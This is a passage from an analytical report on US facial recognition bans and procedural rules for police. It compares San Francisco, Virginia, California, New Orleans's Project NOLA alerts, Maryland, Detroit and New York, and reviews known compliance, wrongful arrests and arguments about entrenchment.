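The threat of lawsuits may still affect how police behave. A California law requires police to get elected officials' approval before acquiring military equipment, but EFF says the San Francisco police knowingly ignored it because it had no enforcement mechanism. If the supervisors adopt Matt Dorsey's proposal to stop paying winning plaintiffs' legal fees, the facial recognition ban would also become harder to enforce.

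The city's own supervision is weak. In October 2025, the City and County of San Francisco (2025) reported that no entity was responsible for monitoring compliance with the surveillance law, and recommended designating one. It also warned of conflicts of interest in the handling of complaints. Nine months later, however, the supervisors voted 7–4 for a 362-page ordinance that, among many other changes, reduces audits of the city's surveillance technology from every year to every five years, as Mission Local (2026) reports. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that the frequency of audits was crucial to civil liberties. Myrna Melgar, who also voted no, agreed with the substance of the changes but disliked passing so many at once.

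None of these changes repeals the ban, but they make a breach less likely to surface. The supervisors could adopt them without defending or even mentioning facial recognition. Even when the audit was still annual, the supervisors waited almost three years to receive the department's account of the first illegal request.

### Virginia's one-year ban

Virginia is the clearest case of a ban that did not last. Its 2021 law, which took effect that July, barred local police from buying or deploying facial recognition unless a later statute expressly authorized it. Police could not rely on a general grant of power as authorization. The law did not cover the State Police, and it had no end date.

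The legislature passed the authorizing statute the following spring, and it took effect on July 1, 2022, exactly a year after the ban. Republicans had won the governorship and the lower house in between, but a Democratic senator, Scott Surovell, sponsored the replacement, so the change of party control is at most part of the explanation.

The new law gave local police a power they had lacked under the ban. They can use facial recognition without a warrant to search for anyone they reasonably suspect of a crime, and for victims, witnesses, missing people and the dead. They may not use it to track people in public in real time, and a match cannot serve as probable cause for an arrest. An officer who runs a search for an unauthorized purpose commits a misdemeanor, a heavier penalty than San Francisco's ban carries. The law also set conditions for the State Police, which the ban had not covered.

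This is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who wants a ban. Only a new statute could end the ban, and its opponents got one passed in less than a year. Requiring a new statute prevents police departments from lifting a ban themselves and keeps it in place if legislators delay, but it doesn't protect the ban from a legislature that has changed its mind.

It may have been possible to repeal the ban partly because few people on either side had much at stake in it yet. Even after the repeal, only three departments in the state's survey admitted to any use of facial recognition.

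### California's expiry

California's three-year moratorium was narrower from the start. It covered only body cameras and their footage, so police could still run facial recognition on an image from a shop's camera.

In 2022, state senator Steven Bradford proposed removing the end date. The bill failed on the Senate floor, and the moratorium expired on January 1, 2023. Its opponents only had to defeat one bill, whereas opponents in Virginia had to pass one. An expiry date is therefore a significant concession, even if both sides present it as a formality when they agree on it.

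The expiry of a ban is weaker evidence of what legislators want than a repeal would be. California's legislators never voted to allow facial recognition on body cameras. Their ban expired because they did not renew it, which had the same legal effect as repealing it.

### Proposition E

San Francisco voters may have created an exception to the city's facial recognition ban when they passed Proposition E in March 2024, though lawyers disagree about whether they did. The measure's looser approval process doesn't change the ban, but a separate clause exempts the police's public safety cameras and drones from the chapter of the city code that contains it.

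The City Attorney's Office read this as a loophole. Its summary for voters, quoted in Mission Local (2024), said the measure allowed police drones and cameras without the usual approvals, "including those with facial recognition technology". EFF's lawyers thought the 2019 ban would still override the measure. SFist (2024), reporting on the illegal searches two months after the vote, assumed that police could now fly drones with facial recognition.

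The text of San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024) contains support for both sides. In EFF's favor, it never mentions facial recognition, states that voters intend to amend only the words marked as changed, and leaves the ban's wording unchanged. It also makes police use of technology subject to the city's policies on privacy and civil liberties.

On the other side, the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of its chapter, but that does not help if the whole chapter no longer applies to drones. Proposition E also provides that its drone rules override any conflicting ordinance. For drones, the City Attorney's reading seems at least as good as EFF's.

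It is weaker for fixed cameras. The measure exempts the *installation* of a camera that the police chief has approved. If an officer uploads a still from such a camera to a facial recognition program, the ban should still cover the search, because the program is not part of the installation. A camera with the software built in would be a harder case.

The supervisors could settle the question by writing the ban into the new drone and camera rules. That requires eight of their eleven votes until January 1, 2027, when an ordinary majority will be enough. Their votes over the past two years do not suggest that they will do it soon.

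Proposition E is a more worrying kind of erosion than Virginia's repeal because it is easier to miss. Virginia's legislators openly decided to let police use facial recognition. San Francisco's voters were voting on a long measure about car chases, paperwork, cameras and drones, and they could have supported it for any of those reasons without wanting to change the ban.

### The bans that remain

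Most city bans have survived. By one count there were about 23 at the end of 2021, and MacMillan, using the Security Industry Association's list, reported bans in 21 cities or counties plus Vermont in May 2024. The counts may define bans differently, but they suggest that a wave of repeals is unlikely to have occurred. State bans have done worse. Of those in Virginia, California and Vermont, only Vermont's is left, and it has an exception. Three laws are too few to show that state bans are more fragile, but that would be plausible, since police lobbies are strong in state capitals and most of the cities that passed bans lean left.

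| Place | Passed or in effect | Scope | Known breaches | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2019 | City departments, including information from others | At least 5 searches | In force; dispute over drones and cameras |
| Oakland and Berkeley | 2019 | City government | None documented | In force in 2024 |
| Alameda, California | 2019 | City government; other agencies' systems may be open to it | None documented | In force in 2024 |
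| Northampton, Massachusetts | 2019 | City government; police and ACLU disagree about outside results | None documented | No repeal known |
| California | 2020 | Police body cameras | None documented | Expired January 2023 |
| Austin | 2020 | City employees, including information from others | At least 6 requests and 13 results | No repeal known; new oversight law in 2026 |
| Boston, Pittsburgh and Madison | 2020 | City government, with openings for outside results | None documented | No repeal known |
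| Easthampton, Massachusetts | 2020 | City government; police say other agencies' results are allowed | None documented | No repeal known |
| Santa Cruz, California; Jackson, Mississippi; Portland, Maine | 2020 | City government | None documented | In force in 2024 |
| Portland, Oregon | 2020 | City bureaus and private businesses | None documented | No repeal known |
| Vermont | 2020 | Police, except in cases of child sexual exploitation | None documented | In force as a moratorium |
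| New Orleans | 2020 | City government | None documented | Repealed in 2022 |
| Virginia | 2021 | Local police | None documented | Replaced in July 2022 |
| Maine | 2021 | State and local government, with exceptions for serious crimes | None documented | In force |

"None documented" is weak evidence that a ban has held. MacMillan's review found breaches in both cities it focused on, and nobody has published a comparable search of police emails for most of the others. Where the law lets police use facial recognition results from outside sources, there may also be no breach to document.

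Legislators in Minnesota and in Congress proposed bans again in 2026. A bill in New York City targets private businesses. Under a 2021 city law, these businesses only have to post signs about biometric collection and refrain from selling the data.

If Portland is any guide, the New York bill will face better organized opposition than most police bans did. Amazon lobbied Portland's government for the first time over the city's ordinance, spending $12,000. The local business alliance asked for exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks, which would have left few businesses for the law to cover, but Portland passed the ban anyway.

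### Cities with little to give up

Nearly all of this evidence has a selection problem. San Francisco's police said before the ban that they did not use facial recognition, according to Police Magazine. Pittsburgh's police have said the same. Many of the other places on the list are small and liberal, and Easthampton, with about 16,000 people, would probably never have had a facial recognition unit.

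A ban is easy to pass and obey in a city whose police don't use facial recognition. There is also less pressure to repeal it, because the police have no solved cases to credit to the software. The low number of breaches and the high survival rate of bans could therefore both come from weak demand for the technology, with little effect from the bans themselves. Comparing cities with and without bans will tend to overstate that effect.

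Austin is some evidence against this explanation. Its detectives wanted searches enough that they passed around the name of a helpful officer 30 miles away, yet they got only thirteen known results in 21 months. They would surely have run more searches with their own Clearview account. But Austin is a single city, and the emails came from one suburb.

The best test would be a large city that banned facial recognition after its police had come to rely on it, but hardly any city has done this. Councils tend not to pass a ban where police have a working system and want to keep it. The evidence is therefore mostly about whether bans stop police from adopting facial recognition, and there is very little evidence on whether they can make police give it up.

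## Do procedural rules bind the police?

New Orleans came closer than most cities to banning facial recognition after its police had started to rely on it. For years the city denied that officers used the software. In November 2020 a local news site reported that they did, apparently without the police superintendent's knowledge. A month later the city council banned facial recognition and several other surveillance tools (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*). The council replaced the ban with procedural rules after only nineteen months, so New Orleans shows how one police force behaved under such rules after a ban.

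### The rules of 2022

Violent crime rose in New Orleans after the ban, as it did in most big American cities, while the police force shrank to its smallest size in decades. The police, Mayor LaToya Cantrell and a coalition of more than a hundred businesses and civic groups pressed the council to lift the ban. Jason Williams, who had helped write the ban as a council member and was now the district attorney, did too. In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let police request searches when investigating violent crimes, as Police Magazine reported. In August it unanimously passed a second ordinance, written by three members who had opposed the repeal, that requires the police to give the council data on their searches.

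Under these rules, a detective submits a request form and a still image to a state fusion center in Baton Rouge. Trained examiners there run the search and return a match only if at least two of them agree. The police may use the technology for violent crimes and missing people, but never as a general "surveillance tool" for tracking people in public.

Verite News reported the first results, for the nine months from October 2022 to July 2023. Detectives made 15 requests, 14 about Black men and one about a Black woman. One detective canceled a request after identifying the suspect another way, and the department's policy ruled out another because it concerned identity fraud. The other 13 produced five matches. Two were bad, and in a third case detectives arrested someone else after finding that the matched person had not been in the area during the homicide. The other two cases were still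 open, and nobody had been arrested on a match.

Opponents of the repeal took this as proof that the technology was useless. It is also what we would hope to see if the rules were working, since someone refused an improper request and detectives dropped a match that did not hold up. A federally mandated audit in 2023 reported that detectives complained the process took too long and often found nobody. By May 2025, the process had contributed to one arrest in two and a half years.

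### Live alerts from Project NOLA

Officers had a faster option in Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by former New Orleans police officer Bryan Lagarde. It has access to about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars and other private buildings. After a local woman left the group $87,000, Lagarde bought cameras that could recognize a face from about 700 feet away. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed that more than 200 of these had been scanning the streets since early 2023. When the software found a match with Lagarde's watchlist, it sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones.

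No still image went to Baton Rouge, and no second examiner checked the match. Lagarde also decided who was on the watchlist. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* reported that his "hot lists" had about 250 people on them in December 2025, including some whom no agency had asked him to find. He said the system produced hundreds of hits on busy days. Many of those hits must be repeat sightings of the same people, but some are probably misidentifications, and Project NOLA has published no error rate.

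Project NOLA claimed on Facebook that the cameras had played a role in at least 34 arrests. The police left all of them out of their mandatory reports to the council, which listed the one arrest from the lawful process. If both figures are right, the reports covered one in 35 of the known arrests. The true share could be higher, because a police sergeant told the Post that Lagarde sometimes overstates his role, and other agencies may have made some of the arrests. It could also be lower, because Lagarde says he posts only a small fraction of his matches.

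In one case, a detective looking for a man who had snatched a cellphone sent Lagarde stills from the city's own cameras and asked for help finding him. Lagarde searched old footage for the suspect's clothing, found a clearer view of his face, and used facial recognition to get a possible name. The detective then found a man on social media whose tattoos matched the suspect's and obtained a warrant. Lagarde put the man's face on the watchlist, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter. In their report, the police credited Lagarde with helping to identify the suspect but did not mention facial recognition. The man pleaded guilty to theft.

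Nothing suggests that he was innocent, and the detective did look for other evidence. But a defense lawyer reading that report would have had no reason to ask about the software. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, pointed out that a private group has no duty to hand over its matches either.

The safeguards covered the usual ways a police department gets a facial recognition search, which are buying software or sending a request to another agency. New Orleans had no contract with Project NOLA and paid it nothing, and officers signed up for the alerts individually, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI*. The council therefore had no purchase to approve, and supervisors had no request form to refuse. Several of the cameras looked identical to models made by Dahua, a Chinese company whose products federal agencies may not buy. The police superintendent,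 Anne Kirkpatrick, told the Post that she had not known who made the cameras or the app.

Williams, the district attorney, argued that the police had broken no rule. He said that Lagarde reporting a crime on some block is no different from "Miss Johnson looking out of her window". The comparison fits an unprompted phone call reasonably well, but it fits the cellphone case poorly because the detective asked for help. A neighbor at her window also would not recognize 250 wanted people by sight.

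### A suspension and a withdrawn ordinance

The Post began requesting public records about the alerts in February 2025. In early April a police captain flagged the alerts as a possible problem, and on April 8 Kirkpatrick told Project NOLA to turn them off until she was sure they were lawful. Nobody can say whether the captain would have flagged the alerts without the reporters' requests.

After the suspension, Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and passed on locations to the police by phone, text and email, while the state police and federal agencies kept receiving the alerts automatically. When ten people escaped from the city's jail that May, the cameras found two of them within ten minutes of the state police sending their details, which led to one arrest. Kirkpatrick said the escape was "the exact reason" the technology was so critical. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police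 seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that in June she asked the council to let her officers receive the alerts.

*New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) describes an ordinance that council members Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas had ready. It would have let the police use live facial recognition to find missing people and investigate 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The police could have contracted with Project NOLA or built their own system. Kirkpatrick preferred that they build their own because the city would then control it. The ordinance would have forbidden using the data for immigration enforcement or to investigate people seeking abortions.

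Agaro (2025) argued in *Project Dystopia*, published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that the police had shown they could not follow even modest restrictions and that the council should restore the 2020 ban. But the most effective objection concerned a state law. Since August 2025, Louisiana's Act 399 has made it a felony for local officials to refuse a formal request for cooperation from federal immigration agencies. An official who refused such a request in order to keep a city's promise not to share its data would therefore be committing a crime. JP Morrell, one of the two council members who had voted against lifting the ban, said he would oppose the bill for this reason.

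The council postponed its vote several times, and Thomas, by then a candidate for mayor, withdrew the bill. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* quotes a campaign spokesperson, who said the bill needed "further study on impacts" and mentioned the state law.

Meanwhile, in September 2025, Project NOLA disciplined the police by cutting off the department's remote access to all its cameras, because someone had given footage of a homicide to a television company. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that Project NOLA restored access after meeting with Kirkpatrick in November. The live alerts stayed off, and the 2022 rules still applied.

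In December Lagarde said he was still sending the department "unsolicited" tips when his cameras spotted someone it wanted. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana thought the city had "defaulted to a private model". The network was still operating in August 2026, when Current Affairs published *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. That month the council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that in September the city turned down money from a $300 million federal program for high-tech policing.

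The council has neither legalized live scanning nor stopped the tips. Its new drone rule relies on the police's own reports, and such reports failed to reveal Project NOLA.

### Maryland's self-audits

Maryland also relies on the police to check their own work. *Md. Code, Crim. Proc. § 2-505* requires every agency that uses facial recognition to put an employee in charge of compliance and to complete an audit by October 1 each year. Agencies also publish annual figures and send them to the governor's crime prevention office by May 1. That office must give the legislature a combined report by October 1, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Criminal Procedure § 2-510* (2025).

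Six agencies reported searches for 2024. Maryland has well over a hundred police agencies, but the reporting duty applies only to those that use or contract for facial recognition, so the six could be all of the agencies required to report or a small fraction of them. To calculate the compliance rate, the state would need a list of every agency with access, or a survey like Virginia's.

Montgomery County Police Department's *MCPD 2025 Facial Recognition Annual Data Report* shows what a compliant agency discloses. The department ran 71 searches in 2025, which produced 26 leads, and identified no unauthorized use. Twenty-nine of the searches were for robbery cases and 17 were for homicides.

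The county seems to have met its reporting duty, but many kinds of breach would not show up in its figures. The county lists two searches only under drug laws. The one drug offense known to be on Maryland's list is importing fentanyl, so a reader cannot tell whether these searches qualified under that item, under the vague one about ongoing threats to public safety, or not at all. The county also gives the person's race as unknown for 18 of the 26 leads, which leaves only eight cases for checking whether the searches fell mostly on one group.

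As far as the published figures show, no Maryland agency has reported a breach of the 2024 law, so there has been no penalty. Craig Johnson's successful appeal concerned a search that predated the law.

In Maryland, the police also wrote the guidance. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's model policy bans live identification and requires an authorized user to verify every lead independently, but that user can be another police employee looking at the same two photographs. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU told Government Technology that the State Police had written a "book report on state law". He recommended Detroit's policy instead.

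### Detroit after the Williams settlement

Detroit's police bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. In 2019 the Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian oversight body, approved fairly strict rules. The rules limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, banned live scanning and use at protests, and required an analyst and a supervisor to verify each match. A match could never be the only basis for an arrest, and officers who broke the rules could lose their jobs. Police later arrested two innocent people, Robert Williams in January 2020 and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023.

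Williams's 2024 settlement requires Detroit police to have evidence beyond a facial recognition match before they hold a photo lineup, the step at which these cases had gone wrong. Police also had to review their cases from 2017 to 2023 and notify a prosecutor of any arrest they found that was made without such evidence, according to Insurance Journal (2024). A court can enforce the terms for four years, according to TheBlaze's *Detroit Police Department updates its policies around facial recognition technologies*.

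Searches then fell sharply. BridgeDetroit reports 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The department called the 2025 figure a 91% drop from 2023, which implies about 100 searches that year. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) covers the year up to December 21. Of the nine searches, three concerned murders, three aggravated assaults and three robberies. All nine photographs showed Black men. One search produced a lead, and the department counted no violations of its policy.

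In 2020, by contrast, 60% of the department's 115 requests produced a possible match. If the true rate were still 60%, bad luck would not explain getting only one lead from nine searches. Detectives may now use the software only in the hardest cases, or the department may define a lead more strictly.

Dividing by population shows how large the change was.

| Place and period | Searches or results per 100,000 residents per year |
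|---|---|
| New York, 2019 | 117 |
| Detroit, 2020 | 18 |
| Montgomery County, 2025 | 7 |
| Detroit, 2025 | 1.4 |
| Austin under its ban, 2022–24 | 0.8 known |

Detroit now reports running facial recognition searches at less than twice the rate of known breaches of Austin's facial recognition law. This is the best evidence that rules can bind the police, and Detroit had depended on the software.

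Whether the text of the rules caused the decline is less clear. The department credits the new policies, but they took effect in August 2024. It ran 28 searches in that whole year, so the decline had probably already begun. By then at least three people had sued the city over misidentification, and detectives may have stopped searching because mistakes had become expensive.

The record also has gaps. The Michigan State Police run searches for local departments, and Detroit says it includes those in its reports. When BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own count, the agency wanted $1,000 to produce the records. Detroit says it has finished the review of past cases, but a spokesperson could not immediately provide a summary, so the public can't tell whether the police found other people in Williams's position.

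### New York's disclosure law

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, or POST Act, requires less of the police than any of these regimes. Since 2020 they have had to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, but nobody has to approve it. The inspector general for the police, who works in the city's Department of Investigation, audits the policies every year.

The first audit, announced in 2022 in the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report*, made 15 recommendations. One problem was that the police had technically complied with the law by using very general language. The inspector general called a passage on data sharing "so broad and general" that the public learned nothing specific about which agencies could see the data, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid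 revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*. Daily Dot reports that the police rejected 14 of the recommendations. They agreed to consider the other one, which was about issuing press releases.

Unlike the inspector general, the city council could compel the police, and in April 2025 it passed a set of amendments. One of them, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 55* (2025), requires a written facial recognition policy, records of any changes officers make to a probe image, and a published annual audit. After another took effect, the police rewrote all their surveillance policies, including NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026).

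According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report* (2026), the police had fully implemented six of the 15 recommendations by February 2026 and partly implemented three. They had accepted two in principle, were considering one and still rejected three. Two of the 15 dealt directly with facial recognition. The police had written guidelines for altering probe images, more than three years after the inspector general asked for them. They had also accepted periodic audits of the unit that runs the searches, but had not yet put them into practice.

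These percentages measure whether the department's policies are adequate, and show little about whether detectives follow them. At a council hearing in February 2025, a deputy police commissioner acknowledged that officers had not always followed policy perfectly. citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025) also records a council member complaining that the department had not updated its public facial recognition statistics since 2019.

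In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, asked the inspector general to investigate. Its *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025) describes two ways around the rules. Department policy restricts searches to the department's own arrest and parole photographs unless a senior official approves an exception. In one case the official search unit found no match, but a few hours later a unit in the Intelligence Division found one. That match led to the wrongful arrest of Trevis Williams, who did not fit the description the victim gave. Legal Aid did not know which photographs the second unit had searched or whether anyone had approved the search, so the breach is an allegation.

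In June 2024, a New York fire marshal ran a photograph of a pro-Palestinian student protester through the fire department's facial recognition software and emailed the results to an NYPD detective. A criminal court judge concluded that the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not". Police officers in San Francisco and Austin got around their bans in a similar way, by asking another agency to run searches for them.

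The new annual audit would probably miss both cases. It covers the police department's own requests and searches, and must include how many produced possible matches. It does not have to count wrongful arrests or searches that another city agency ran as a favor. The inspector general published two investigations in 2025, but they were about the department's social media posts and its gang database.

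| | Main duty | Known compliance | Who found the breach | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Use the state center; report searches to the council | About 1 in 35 known arrests reported | Reporters and a police captain | The superintendent suspended live alerts |
| Maryland | Annual audit and report | Six agencies reported for 2024; the number required to is unknown | No breach reported under the 2024 law | None |
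| Detroit | Independent evidence before a lineup; regular reports | No violations in nine searches, by the department's count | People whom police had wrongly arrested, before the settlement | A settlement that a court can enforce |
| New York | Published policies and audits | 6 of 15 recommendations fully implemented | The inspector general for policies, defense lawyers for searches | The council strengthened the law |

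### Wrongful arrests

By May 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. By spring 2026 the ACLU had counted at least 14. Both counts are minimums. Jerome Greco of the Legal Aid Society told the New York City Council that some clients had chosen not to come forward because they did not want their names in the newspapers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Jerome Greco, Digital Forensic Director of the Legal Aid Society* (2025).

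Five of the known cases happened in Detroit, New York and the suburbs of New Orleans, so they can be compared with the safeguards in force there.

| Person arrested | Place and date | Safeguard that should have helped | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | A written policy on using matches | Absent until that year |
| Robert Williams | Detroit, 2020 | Independent evidence before a lineup | Absent |
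| Randal Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, 2022 | Agreement between two examiners, as in New Orleans | Did not bind the parish sheriff |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | Human review and a ban on arrests from a match alone | Apparently followed, without effect |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | Limits on which photographs police may search | Allegedly ignored |

Reid lived in Georgia and had never been to Louisiana, but spent nearly a week in jail over a robbery of luxury purses. Agaro attributes his arrest to the New Orleans police. Verite News identifies the agency as the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office, which polices neighboring suburbs, so New Orleans's rules would not have protected him even if fully obeyed.

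Woodruff's case should worry supporters of rules the most. The department had a policy, and as far as the public account shows, officers did not arrest her on the match alone but held a photo lineup first. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the police chief defended the software and blamed the detective's handling of the lineup. The detective knew that no witness had described the carjacker as pregnant, but did not go back to ask. The lineup could satisfy the policy even though it added little independent evidence.

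There were similar warning signs in the other cases. Oliver had full sleeves of tattoos that the suspect lacked, and Trevis Williams did not match the victim's description. Corroboration rules make officers look for more evidence in favor of a match. In these cases there was already evidence against the match, and it seems nobody had to record why it was discounted.

A ban would have prevented all five searches if everyone had obeyed it. But to protect Reid and Trevis Williams, it would have had to cover the right agency and prevent officers from getting around it through another unit.

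### How breaches come to light

Supporters of rules can call New Orleans a partial success. If the city had repealed its ban without adopting rules, the live alerts would have been legal, and a captain reviewing them would have had no violation to report. The 2022 rules gave Kirkpatrick a standard, and she applied it even though she liked the program. The Post could also compare the mandatory reports with Project NOLA's Facebook posts, and the difference between one arrest and 34 showed how little the council had been told.

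This is a good argument for having rules rather than no law, but a weaker argument against a ban. A ban would also have given Kirkpatrick a standard, and a simpler one if it covered information from outside groups, as San Francisco's does. Reporters could still have found the alerts through Facebook posts and emails, much as they found the breaches in Austin.

Under both approaches, outsiders did the most to expose breaches. In New York they relied on ordinary police paperwork, since the detective in Trevis Williams's case had filed one form recording no match and another, hours later, recording a match. A wrongful arrest also tends to surface sooner than other breaches because the person arrested knows something has gone wrong. The alerts in New Orleans ran for about two years, and San Francisco's supervisors didn't hear about the city's first illegal search for almost three. In both cities,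 the known breaches had mostly led to people the police were looking for, or to nobody.

Once someone discovers a facial recognition search, a violation is still easier to prove under a ban than under procedural rules, because fewer details matter. But even under San Francisco's ban, it matters whether the officer asked for the result, and Williams's argument about Miss Johnson depends entirely on that detail.

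Procedural rules have the advantage of requiring the police to keep records, but a ban can also come with a reporting duty. San Francisco combines its ban with such a duty, and its police produced the only mandatory report in these cities that disclosed illegal searches.

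## Do procedural rules entrench the technology?

Detroit's police ran only nine facial recognition searches in 2025, but they still have the software and can now tell its opponents that the rules are working. So a rule can restrain the police and still entrench the technology. Whether it entrenches the technology depends on whether the alternative was a ban or no law at all.

### How a rule could make removal harder

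Law professor Margot Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) examines laws that treat the harms of AI as risks to assess and reduce, with tools such as impact assessments and audits. Kaminski argues that this kind of regulation "typically assumes a technology will be adopted despite its harms".

Procedural rules could entrench a technology at a city council in this way. Suppose the police propose license plate readers, cameras that log every passing car, and the law requires a report on the possible harms and how to reduce them. A resident objects that the database would show where people worship, and the police offer to delete the data after 30 days. Another worries about immigration agents, and the police promise not to share it. The council is soon discussing whether 30 days should be 14. A member who still wants to refuse has to explain why, after the police have agreed to fix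 every problem on the list. Harms that are hard to measure, such as the feeling of being watched, tend to drop out of the discussion. Kaminski also warns that the process can disguise policy decisions as technical ones.

Some laws still allow officials to reject a technology. Under Oakland's ordinance, the city's Privacy Advisory Commission reviews each approved technology every year. It must advise the council either that the benefits outweigh the costs, that use should cease, or that the policy needs changes, according to the commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda Packet* (2026).

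The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a different process in *Working Law* (2016). American civil rights statutes forbade employment discrimination but didn't make clear how employers should comply. Employers wrote policies and set up grievance procedures, and judges came to treat these as evidence of compliance without looking closely at whether they worked. Ari Waldman, a law professor, argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that the same thing was happening with companies' privacy policies, assessments and training. If police surveillance follows this pattern, a department with complete paperwork will be hard to challenge, whatever its officers do, because officials will cite the paperwork as a reason to keep the system.

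Habituation could also entrench a technology. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan point out in *Privacy Nicks* that American privacy law depends on what people expect, and that people expect what they are used to. A single doorbell camera does too little harm to be addressed by law. Once the cameras are common, people expect to be filmed at the door, and lawmakers and judges use that as the baseline for the next, slightly more intrusive device. Hartzog and colleagues call these small intrusions "nicks", as in death by a thousand cuts. They warn that "there is no rule to stop us from tolerating everything", and their remedies include outright bans on some tools.

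Finally, contracts and police reliance can entrench the technology. A city pays for installation and trains its officers, and detectives start to build cases on the results. Each solved case becomes an argument for renewal. Reliance can also change the rule itself. San Diego's surveillance ordinance gave the city a year to review the equipment it already owned, but the council extended this by three years, to 2026. Without the extension, the city would probably have had to pause tools it used every day, according to Cities Today.

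Habituation and reliance come from using the technology, and police can use it at least as freely where there is no law. They are reasons to prefer a ban to rules, but give little reason to prefer no law to rules. The effects that Kaminski and Edelman describe come from the rules themselves, so those are the effects to look for when comparing rules with no law.

| Source of entrenchment | What it predicts | Would it happen with no law? |
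|---|---|---|
| Debate moves from whether to how | Oversight bodies amend proposals but rarely refuse them | No |
| Paperwork counts as compliance | Officials cite safeguards as a reason to keep a system, even after breaches | Mostly no |
| People get used to surveillance | Permitted uses widen and opposition fades | Yes |
| Contracts and police reliance | Withdrawals are rare, especially once police have used a system for years | Yes |

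### How often oversight bodies refuse

Jurisdictions with surveillance oversight ordinances very rarely refuse a technology. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), which urges Portland, Oregon, to pass such an ordinance, covers the seven California jurisdictions that had one by January 2022. These jurisdictions had permanently rejected one proposal and had never ordered a department to stop using equipment it already had. Santa Clara County had introduced policies for more than 130 types of technology, and the other six averaged about ten policies each, so the rejection rate was roughly one in 190.

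The document presents this as good news. It quotes Michael Ford, who manages parking programs for Oakland, as saying that the ordinance "clearly helped our proposals sail through the City Council". The quotation seems to support Kaminski's argument strongly, but Ford was talking about parking and transport technology, much of which may have deserved approval.

There are other innocent explanations for a low refusal rate. Departments may drop bad ideas before proposing them, and nobody counts those. Councils may also change much of what they approve. They sent several proposals back for more work, and in Oakland, review led to a warrant requirement for cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone tower to locate people's phones.

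However, San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley banned facial recognition before any department had proposed using it. Their elected officials almost never rejected a technology after a review, but they did pass a ban when one was proposed. This fits Kaminski's view that the form of the law shapes the decision, although it is also easier to refuse something that no department is asking for.

Advisory boards oppose police surveillance technology more often than the politicians they advise do. In February 2021 Oakland's commission recommended suspending the police's license plate readers for two years. The police had admitted to keeping data for two years, although their own policy set a six-month limit. They later conceded that they had done no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. A council committee responded by ordering the police to hand over the missing documents. According to The Oaklandside's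 *Lauded as a national model* (2021), Brian Hofer, who chaired the commission, had been asking for records since 2019 and sued the city that September.

Edelman's theory would predict that police complete all the required paperwork without changing their practice. Oakland's police did not complete the paperwork, and they still kept their license plate readers. That looks more like reliance on the technology, or a council that did not want a fight with its police department.

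A shortage of staff may also have been part of the cause. Oakland's commissioners were volunteers without a lawyer of their own, while Seattle had three full-time employees working on its surveillance ordinance. Hofer told The Oaklandside that he did not think the model could work "at all without an inspector general". If the problem is tired volunteers, a city can fix it with money, but the problem Kaminski describes would persist however many people worked on the reviews.

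The commission later said no again, voting 4–2 against a new policy for the police's cameras from Flock Safety, the main company in this dispute (Briefly, *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*).

In one evening in December 2025, San Diego's council reviewed 54 police surveillance policies and kept them all, with some modifications, approving 52 unanimously. The meeting lasted nearly six hours, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). That is an average of less than seven minutes per policy, and the two controversial ones must have taken up most of the time. A month earlier, the city's Privacy Advisory Board had recommended that San Diego stop using its license plate readers.

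### Whether the rules loosen over time

If people get used to surveillance, we would expect legislators to relax the rules over time. San Diego's council amended its ordinance in July 2023 to narrow the definition of surveillance technology and allow more time, and San Francisco has cut back its reports and audits. But Utah added a warrant rule three years after its first facial recognition law, Detroit accepted stricter limits on photo lineups, and New York's council strengthened its disclosure law. New Orleans considered legalizing live scanning but did not.

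San Francisco and San Diego changed broad ordinances that create paperwork for many departments. The changes in Utah and Detroit dealt with facial recognition or similar identification, and came after public worry about specific abuses or mistakes. These cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they do not look like a steady loosening of the rules.

### San Diego's two shutdowns

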